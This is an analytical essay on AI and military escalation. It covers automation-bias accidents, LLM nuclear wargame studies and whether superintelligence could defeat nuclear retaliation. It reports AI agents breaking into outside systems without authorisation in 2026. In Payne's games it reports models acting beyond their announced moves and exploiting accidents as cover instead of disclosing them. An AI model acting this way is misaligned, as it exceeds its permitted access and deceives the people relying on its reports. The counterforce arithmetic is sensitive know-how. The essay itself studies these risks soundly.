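In Iraq in 2003, the people supervising an automated air-defence system did not catch its mistakes. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile aimed at radars. British investigators found that the soldiers had about a minute to decide. The soldiers had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and much of the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture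 had not arrived. If they had waited a little longer, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the jet's course changed.

A day or two later, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was preparing to fire on him, and attacked it. The radar belonged to another Patriot, and nobody was killed. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot. In Scharre's account, the operators saw a track for a missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

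The Patriot could have done this even if its software was rarely wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Suppose the software identified 99.99% of the flights correctly and mistook the rest for missiles. It would still have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile alarms would have been false. A crew that had learned to trust the system would have had no obvious way to tell which alarms were false. Drone software would have the same problem in the strait, where civilian ships and aircraft would greatly outnumber attackers.

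Britain was an ally and wanted an explanation, so the shootdown led to an inquiry. The result might have been very different if the jet had belonged to a neutral country that already distrusted the United States.

### India's missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, an Indian supersonic cruise missile, apparently without a live warhead, came down near the town of Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force had detected it as a fast object over India at 6:43 p.m. It then turned towards Pakistan and came down seven minutes after it was detected.

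Pakistan did not fire back. Its military publicly described the missile's flight the next day and demanded an explanation. India admitted on 11 March that it had launched the missile by accident and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

People hardly had time in those seven minutes to recognise the missile, let alone work out why India had fired it. The incident stayed small because Pakistan decided how to respond after the missile had landed, when it could see how little damage there was. Software programmed to respond to any missile in flight would have acted before the damage was known.

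The timing also helped, because the two countries were at peace and one missile on a quiet evening made no sense as an attack. The same missile would have been much harder to discount during the fighting of May 2025. India's first explanation, like America's in 1988, was incomplete. It mentioned a malfunction but no failure by Indian officers. Dismissing the officers made the claim of an accident more believable, but India did so only five months later.

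### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash is the best-documented case of automated systems making each other's behaviour worse. Share prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment company began selling about $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts, 75,000 in all, that tracked the main American share index. Its program sold at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

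High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, as the price fell, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but together ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

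At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and then recovered. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

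People who fear a flash war are right about the mechanism. No program had to malfunction. The selling program followed its owners' instructions, and the damage came from a rule based on volume but not price. Two navies could easily write rules with a similar gap.

But the rescue doesn't carry over to war. Every order for the contract passed through the exchange's computers, so one safeguard could stop all the traders at once, and none of them lost by obeying. A navy that stopped its drones for five seconds would give the enemy a five-second advantage. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterwards, which can't be done with a sinking. And buyers had good reason to return once shares were obviously cheap, while a pause in a battle may leave the two sides angrier than before.

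As stock prices fell, many automated trading programs detected that something was wrong and switched themselves off, as their owners had intended. This left fewer buyers and made the crash worse. A drone that withdraws when its readings stop making sense reduces the danger instead, because it removes a weapon from the fight. A navy could therefore use this kind of safeguard, even though it failed in the stock market, if it was willing to lose some ground when the alarm was false.

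It also took years to understand the crash. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed. In a flash war, governments would want to know much sooner who had started it.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

Experiments can measure how often people miss a machine's mistakes, which the accidents don't show because mistakes that people catch rarely make the news. In 1999 the American psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task in which they watched gauges and responded to certain events. Half had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to announce an event or gave wrong advice. The students knew that the gauges were always correct.

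When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. The aid was fairly reliable, but having it made students much worse at noticing the events it missed, so they were a poor backup for it. The aid could still have been worth using if it had prevented enough other errors.

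These were students with little at stake. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested professional pilots in a flight simulator, where a false warning indicated an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down, and most later remembered at least one confirming sign that had never appeared. Sailors on the *Vincennes* similarly remembered a descent that the ship's tapes did not record.

To study who trusts AI too much, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust the AI's advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too heavily, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. The results broadly fit Horowitz's stages of trust, though an online survey of the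 public can't show how an officer would behave during a missile attack.

Worryingly, a short introductory course might make officers worse supervisors than no course at all. Training that repeatedly showed them the system's actual mistakes would probably work better, because it would give them a reason to check the gauges.

Project Ploughshares cites the researchers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on another bias, people's tendency to act even when doing nothing would bring a better result. This makes delay harder still, yet Petrov and the Pakistani officers of 2022 did well largely by waiting.

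### Targeting software in current wars

In Gaza, according to press accounts cited by Project Ploughshares, officers took 20 seconds to review each target suggested by software, and in practice checked only whether the person was male. At that rate, one officer could approve 180 targets in an hour.

Much of this comes from anonymous Israeli officers describing the early part of the war that began in October 2023. The Israeli military says its analysts must independently verify each target. Israel's use of software to help find targets is well established, but the 20-second reviews remain an allegation, though a detailed and serious one. The officers' accounts also do not show how often the software was wrong or whether a longer review would have caught its errors.

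If the reports are accurate, the rush to approve strikes came from the number of targets that the software produced and that commanders wanted to hit. An officer approving a strike on a man at home usually faces no deadline like that of Captain Rogers, who believed that an aircraft would be able to attack the *Vincennes* within a minute. In principle, an army could avoid the rush by approving fewer strikes, an option that Rogers did not have.

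Russia is reportedly introducing a system called Svod, which combines information from drones, other sensors and battlefield reports into one picture for commanders. According to Project Ploughshares, analysts think one motive was that Russian officers made decisions too slowly in individual engagements. Project Ploughshares also warns that users may trust the system too much and that an enemy could feed it false data. These concerns are reasonable, but they are based on how such systems work rather than on any documented mistake by Svod.

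Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, draws on interviews and a workshop held with the office of NATO's chief scientist. She finds that people are more vulnerable than an AI system's data, algorithms or computing power, because they are open to deception, bias and the loss of skills they no longer practise. But she still recommends that NATO delegate authority in advance for situations where time is very short, to avoid both escalation and paralysis. The *Vincennes* case partly supports her, because asking the admiral for permission added no real check. However, delegating in advance also means settling the rule before the situation arises, and the rule that day was to assume that the aircraft was an enemy.

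### Finding out what the software did

In 2026, several AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got into outside computer systems without authorisation. These incidents are relevant to war mainly because they took so long to discover. In July, agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, about a week after it happened. In August it learned of an earlier intrusion into an Australian government portal, on 18 June, and it told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. Australia and the United States are close allies. Between enemies, a delay like this could be much more dangerous. If one navy's software broke into the other's network during the crisis in the strait, the first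 navy's government might spend a week sincerely denying it. Kunertova warns that failures in complex AI systems are already hard to tell apart from foreign interference, so the other government would have little reason to believe the denial, and even less once the truth came out.

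## Whether AI systems choose escalation in wargames

A government would like to know how its software would act in a crisis before one happens. Several research groups have tried to find this out for large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The researchers give a model the role of a country's leader or the leader's adviser, describe a crisis, and record which action it picks.

Many later studies cite a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions for each over 14 simulated days. The team tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms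 Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear moves were rare outliers that occurred with most of the models.

GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other models. It was also the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the ones rated highly.

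Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They concluded that the models' answers "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario" (quoted in Touchent, 2026, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*). Later work supports the claim about scenario changes more clearly than the claim about aggression.

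### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a much more detailed experiment from King's College London. Three newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much bigger army.

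On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder, which ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres. The models saw only written descriptions of these options, without numbers or ranks.

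Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a player chose one of the nuclear options, even just announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, its action had a 5% to 15% chance of jumping one to three rungs higher than it had chosen. Only that player learned that the jump was an accident.

Each model's record covers 14 games, with the one it played against itself counted twice, once for each side. By Payne's count, Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. At least one side crossed it in 20 of the 21 games. These figures probably overstate deliberate use a little, because they count every move at or above "limited nuclear use" on the ladder, including two higher rungs that only threaten the enemy's homeland. They also include moves that crossed the threshold only because of an accident.

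GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold much more often when the game had a deadline. Without one, it did so in one of its six games and lost all four it played against other models. In its eight games with deadlines, which ranged from 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold every time and won six. In one of these, the two states were competing for mining rights that would go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. In its reasoning, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

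Full nuclear war occurred three times, but only once by choice. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned that the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the accident rule, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical nuclear strikes in the other. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose full war, but he states explicitly in his results section that it did not. The accidents are a fair illustration of how brinkmanship fails. A player that stays one level below all-out war, with a 10% chance of an accident each turn, has about a 41% chance of reaching all-out war within five turns.

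The models sometimes stepped back, but none chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even the purely symbolic one. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of their choices. Many diplomats would welcome that outcome in a real crisis, but losing sides in real wars often have to make concessions to end them.

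Threats didn't achieve much either. After a move at any of the nuclear levels, the other side de-escalated on its next turn only about a quarter of the time. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but at the middle and upper levels of escalation, most of its actions went further than announced. When an accident happened, a model could have told its rival, but Payne quotes reasoning in which models instead treated it as useful cover or as a way to look dangerously unpredictable. A navy whose drone had sunk a patrol boat by mistake could also be tempted to exploit the accident instead of admitting it.

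### What the rules rewarded

The scoring is the most important limit on these results. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a big enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession therefore almost always lost territory. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but deaths did not affect the score. The two states destroyed each other only if both chose full nuclear war on the same turn, so a player that chose it alone could win.

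Payne's game did not show the models the numbers behind the rungs, but it did show them territory changing hands after each turn. Restraint loses under these rules, and a model could have correctly inferred this from the changes in territory. It is therefore hard to tell whether the lack of concessions is due to the language models or to Payne's rules. People playing to win under the same rules might not have conceded much either, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

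His game is also a poor test of signalling. According to his description of the turn order, each side saw the other's announcement only after both had moved. A player could build a reputation over several turns but could never use a warning for its main purpose, which is to prevent the action it warns against.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for confidence in all his findings. But the small sample is not the main problem with the deadline result. Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in one of four games without a deadline and all eight games with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time.

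The bigger problem is that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. The games without a deadline were about alliances and the rise of a new power, while several of those with one were about survival. One briefing warned that hesitation meant total annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another said the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, but that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. It is not surprising that models turned to nuclear weapons after reading such briefings.

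The mining game is better evidence because its briefing had a deadline but didn't mention nuclear weapons or national survival. GPT-5.2 still crossed the threshold in both of its mining games. Payne says that in earlier rounds, when he did not enforce deadlines, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate even after a briefing that called for a first strike, although that scenario isn't on his list of games without deadlines. Together, these results suggest that the deadline mattered, probably because it meant that a side that was behind would certainly lose. The prospect of losing a conventional war had a similar effect in Leo Keay's Taiwan simulations.

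Payne's explanation is that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that enough pressure could overcome this reluctance. He notes that even its nuclear strikes came with instructions to avoid cities. His explanation would fit Rivera's results, in which the most aggressive model was GPT-4-Base, which had no RLHF. But Payne has no access to OpenAI's training methods, and he says he can't prove it.

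### One question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reported much less alarming results. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that tests and supplies data for AI models, wrote 151 short scenarios. About half were on escalation, and the rest were on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every version five times, giving 380,560 answers.

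In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The two nuclear options' combined share of answers ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Jensen and colleagues consider their results consistent with the taboo on using nuclear weapons, whereas Payne concluded that the taboo did not hold the models back.

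Much of this disagreement comes from what the two studies count. Payne's main figures are percentages of games, and each side made about 16 decisions in an average game. If each side had an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, a given side would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, and at least one side would use them in about 48%.

The difference per decision is smaller. Of roughly 616 moves, Payne lists 28 (under 5%) that reached at least limited nuclear use and were followed by another turn. Including the last turns, when losing players gambled, could raise this to about 11% at most. That is still several times the benchmark's rate, but a much smaller gap than 86% against 2%.

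The rest of the difference probably comes from the situations the models are placed in. A model answering a benchmark question has no rival that retaliates, no lead to protect and no score, and its earlier answers have no consequences for it later. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of military targeting by language models, used a game with many turns partly for this reason. It is one of several works to argue that single questions can miss risks that emerge as moves accumulate.

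The choice of models explains less, because GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It looks restrained or reckless depending on the test. Touchent also tested it, in a scenario where it advised the only nuclear power in the last round of a contest and the enemy could not retaliate.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five courses of action in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
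| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power against another | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Advise on the final move against a defenceless enemy | 93% to 100% of runs |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since Payne's count includes some threats and accidents, but correcting for that wouldn't close the gap between 2% and 93%. How likely GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons depends on the situation.

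### The same question, asked again

The benchmark's models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs matched on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt would give it in all five runs on only about 44% of them. More worryingly, on 24% of prompts the five answers included both a nuclear option and a non-nuclear one, so two staff officers who asked the same question a minute apart could get different advice on whether to threaten nuclear war.

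Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

The models' choices varied widely with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use. In a sample of answers they read closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. An earlier benchmark by Jensen and others, summarised by Elbaum and Panter, found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That benchmark used older models and measured escalation in general rather than nuclear options, so both findings could be right.

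Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no clear difference for the other five models. So alarming language alone seems unlikely to explain what happened in Payne's games.

The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and Jensen and colleagues point out that its fixed options leave out private messages, talks with allies and requests for more information. When they added "none of the above" as an option on a small sample, models chose it in 19% of escalation cases. Most of the alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

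### Fifty words of advice

If small changes can make a model more aggressive, they might also make it calmer. Elbaum and Panter tested this in Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800, telling the model to write down its private thoughts on de-escalation before choosing its actions. The average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Asking the model to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by 28%, while giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

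They also lowered the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are. Lowering it almost to zero cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature, since a user with no technical training can make changes like these for free.

The evidence that a de-escalation prompt reduces escalation is fairly thin. Elbaum and Panter tested one small model in one scenario, with ten runs of each version. With the prompt, the countries still escalated over the 14 days, but less. Nuclear actions disappeared, but there had been only about six of them across the ten original runs. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved any of their other goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. This matters because in Payne's games without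 deadlines, GPT-5.2 was restrained but lost to every rival.

Touchent gave nine models the same wargame position in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times each. A launch guaranteed victory, nobody could retaliate, and the instructions never mentioned civilians or morality. In a version where its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. But when its side was losing badly, switching to Japanese made little difference, and Sonnet still launched in 90% of runs.

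The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. With an English question, telling Sonnet to reason in Japanese instead of English cut its launch rate from 93% to 37%. In Japanese, it wrote more often about moral duty and the deaths of millions. Touchent suspects the difference comes from how Japanese writing treats the atomic bombings, although the models almost never mentioned Hiroshima. The translations, which a Claude model produced, are another possible cause.

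Using languages other than English did not reliably reduce nuclear launches. When it was already winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs, and all French and Portuguese runs. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language. Telling Sonnet to do all its analysis in English, an instruction that does not mention weapons, raised its launch rate in the easy-win scenario from 40% to 93%.

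### Is sensitivity reassuring?

A model that escalates less when its user asks for de-escalation is doing what a good adviser should, and a government could require that instruction. But if a model's answer changes with the language or when somebody asks again, it is responding to things that have no bearing on the crisis, and nobody would think to check for all of them in advance.

The useful sensitivity of models to instructions can also increase escalation, so good instructions can restrain a model only if the government using it wants restraint. Elbaum and Panter's instruction reduces escalation because the user wants less of it. A navy trying to win the clash in the strait might write an equally short instruction that its first priority is to keep control of the water, and this might increase escalation.

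Real crises would also create some of the pressures that had the largest effects. Governments issue ultimatums, and leaders under attack fear for their country's survival. A planning officer who accurately described such a crisis to a model might unintentionally recreate the conditions in which GPT-5.2 stopped showing restraint. A military that wanted to rely on these models would therefore have to test them under deadlines and in losing positions, as Payne recommends, since calm answers without those pressures would reveal little about how a model would respond in a crisis.

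Even then, the tests would not verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nobody yet has a method for doing so.

### People facing a rival's AI

AI could also affect escalation by influencing the people who face it. In *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS reports the results of two wargames it ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power. They did not know that the rival was scripted to escalate in every round, from a crisis to limited strikes and then to widespread conventional attacks, including on early-warning radars.

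CSIS split the players at random into two groups. Both knew that the rival used AI, but only one group received an estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its forces and decision-making. In the first round, most players combined diplomacy with other measures, and the groups did not differ significantly in how forcefully they responded. Later, they also did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

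The two groups differed significantly only in the third round. Players who knew about the rival's AI mostly chose limited strikes and tried to leave a way out. Those who didn't know chose a stronger conventional attack, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". This fits the worry that a government that can't predict what the enemy's software will do may attack harder to be safe.

The CSIS experiment varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not how much AI the rival had, and every group faced a rival with some AI. It therefore can't really support CSIS's claim that levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy. With only 29 players, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect. Even if a third of one group and almost two-thirds of the other had chosen a military response, the difference would not have been significant on an ordinary statistical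 test.

The significant result needs similar caution because CSIS reports about six comparisons. If there are no real effects and the tests are independent, six tests at the usual 5% standard have roughly a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. The third round is worth repeating with many more people, including some from outside the United States, which CSIS also suggests.

The players' discussions are perhaps more useful than the statistics. Some worried that attacking the rival's communications would leave the rival's software giving worse advice based on old information. Others were reluctant to attack data centres, because these often share sites with power and telecommunications equipment that civilians need. The players were experienced and thought of both problems in one afternoon, which suggests real planners could too.

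### From a game to a deployed system

Wargames are much better evidence that something can happen than that it won't. One game in which a model fires nuclear weapons is enough to disprove a claim that its training makes this impossible. Claude never chose full nuclear war in its 14 appearances in Payne's tournament, but if it had a 19% chance of doing so in each one, it would still have avoided it in all 14 about one time in 20.

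Games can also compare two versions of the same situation, as Touchent did with languages. These comparisons are more trustworthy than the absolute rates, because any oddity in the rules affects both versions. The absolute rates depend heavily on what the designers chose to reward. Touchent described the launch decision as a move in an academic game, partly because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that launches may therefore just be playing the game well. Human wargames have a similar problem, since players know that nobody will die, but decades of real crises give some idea of how far leaders differ from players, and there is no such record for language models.

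The systems that militaries use would also differ from the models in these studies. They would have their own instructions, classified documents and links to other software, and a person would normally read the output before anything happened. That person might catch a reckless recommendation, or might fail to, as many of the students did in the simulated flying task. None of the language-model studies here measured what happens when an official has a model's advice and a few minutes to decide.

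In the strait, a language model would be much more likely to draft the president's list of options than to fire a weapon, so the benchmark's figures on threats may matter more than the nuclear strikes in Payne's study. If the model lists a nuclear threat in one crisis out of ten, the president will see that option more often than a cautious adviser would have offered it. Jensen and colleagues worry that this could help make such threats seem normal.

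OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these experiments. The newer models may be more restrained, or better at working out that escalation wins. A defence ministry that bought one could not rely on the results for GPT-5.2. It would have to repeat the tests on the complete system, in its own language and with its own instructions, and probably again after each update.

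## Whether superintelligence could remove nuclear retaliation

In Touchent's experiment, several language models launched nuclear weapons in most runs when the enemy could not retaliate. A real government attacking the United States, Russia or China has to expect that enough weapons would survive to destroy its own cities in return. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider this threat of retaliation central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. A superintelligent system might find a way to remove the ability to retaliate.

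If the weaker government in the strait learned that its rival might soon be able to destroy all its nuclear weapons, it would feel pressure to use them before it lost them, and it might mistake a clash between drones for the start of that attack. The stronger government would have less reason to be careful. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that in disputes between nuclear powers, the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war tends to win, even if it is weaker. He pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. A government safe from retaliation could demand much more. A war against a disarmed enemy might be short, but the stronger government alone would decide how far it went.

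Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways to defeat retaliation. An attacker could destroy the weapons, cut the links that carry the order to fire them, or shoot down the missiles in flight. It would probably try all three together, since each could make up for failures in the others.

### Submarines and trucks

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are the hardest weapons to find. A search would have to cover tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and a modern submarine is very quiet compared with the sea around it. Winter-Levy says submarines sometimes collide because they are so hard to detect. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one submarine could lose dozens of cities.

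The US Navy successfully tracked Soviet missile submarines for much of the Cold War, according to *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* by Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. At first, the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Americans had laid underwater microphones. When longer-range missiles let the submarines stay near home, the Americans towed microphones behind ships and tapped Soviet cables. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Pimpale thinks the United States has probably lost this ability since.

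AI might make submarines detectable again by combining signals that are too faint to be useful alone. Pimpale describes satellites that use radar to look for a submarine's wake on the surface, lasers that could reach about 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones that would follow a submarine after it was detected. He doesn't think any one of these would be enough. But he estimates that a country could make nearly all missile submarines detectable within two to four years if AI could automate most of the design and production work.

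Winter-Levy doubts that underwater drones and sensors could find all of an enemy's missile submarines. The attacker would need an enormous number of drones and would have to place some sensors in waters the enemy patrols. The enemy's navy could also confuse the sensors by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. He cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years. Because the attacker must find every submarine at the same moment, a method that finds only some of them is much less useful than it sounds. For example, a laser that works only in clear weather would leave some submarines hidden under cloud on most days.

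China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks. A launcher that moves at 40 km/h for 30 minutes could be anywhere within 20 km of where a satellite last detected it, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres (π × 20²). Suppose one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km. The attacker would need at least 45 warheads to be sure of destroying that one truck. If only 10 minutes passed between the detection and the explosion, the area would shrink to about 140 square kilometres, and five warheads might be enough.

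The area a mobile launcher could have reached grows with the square of the time since it was spotted, so cutting the delay to a third cuts the area to a ninth. AI could shorten the delay considerably, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software that found a launcher in minutes instead of hours would leave a far smaller area to search. Launchers also mostly keep to roads, which narrows the search further.

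But the defender benefits from the same squaring, because a truck that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large. Lalwani adds that crews can hide launchers in tunnels or under netting, move them at night, and build decoys that look and behave like real launchers. None of this needs advanced AI, so a country doesn't have to match its rival's technology to keep its launchers hidden.

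Submarines are slower. One moving at 10 km/h would be within 5 km of its last known position after half an hour, and according to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a modern submarine about 3.6 km away. A handful of bombs would be enough to cover that area, so a submarine's safety depends almost entirely on the attacker not knowing its recent position.

### Delaying the order to retaliate

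An attacker has more time to hunt for the enemy's remaining weapons if the enemy's leaders can't order anyone to fire them. But a communications network too damaged for the kind of controlled war Ball discussed might still carry a single order to fire.

Some parts of the network are extremely hard to disable. Lalwani mentions command bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Pimpale thinks an attacker could probably block communication with submarines for a while, but would struggle to cut all the buried cables to missile silos if the defender had laid enough of them. He estimates, very roughly, that killing a country's leaders would delay its retaliation by about 10 minutes while authority passed to somebody else. Like Carter, he sees a serious drawback in killing leaders, because they are the people who could end the war.

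The effect of AI on cyberattacks is the hardest part to judge. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that states can keep nuclear command systems physically separate from the internet. This doesn't protect them completely, since the Stuxnet virus reached isolated systems. But the attacker can't test its code on the real network, because the defender might discover it and assume that a nuclear attack was about to begin. The code would have to work the first time, after being tested only on imitations of the real systems.

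Even a perfect attack on a country's leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered them to fire. They open it if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

### Two survivors in 200

Suppose an attacker has largely solved these problems and has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 enemy weapons. On average, two would survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

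| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

An attacker with a 99.9% chance of destroying each weapon would still face an 18% chance of retaliation. To reduce that risk to 1%, it would need a 99.995% chance of destroying each weapon.

These figures assume that each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is doubtful. Shared causes of success or failure could help the attacker. Suppose the attack's success depends only on a program that locates the weapons, with a 99% chance of being right about all 200 and a 1% chance of being wrong about all 200. Two weapons still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 13% to 99%, and there is a 1% chance that all 200 survive.

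Failures with a shared cause could also hurt the attacker. Suppose the defender has a 10% chance of noticing the preparations and, if warned, could save half its weapons. The chance that none survives falls only from 13% to 12%, but the average number of survivors rises from two to about 12. Firing more missiles at each target may not help, because they may all fail for the same reason. Two independent shots that each have a 90% chance of success will destroy the target 99% of the time. But if the first missile missed because the software misidentified a decoy as a launcher, the second will hit the same decoy.

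The attacker can't find out in advance which of these cases it is in. As Winter-Levy points out, nobody can rehearse an attack on every enemy submarine. A military could test its sensors, missiles and software separately and multiply their success rates, but that assumes they fail independently, which is in doubt. A superintelligent system might estimate the odds much better than people could, but it would still have to persuade a president to risk the country on an estimate that nobody could check.

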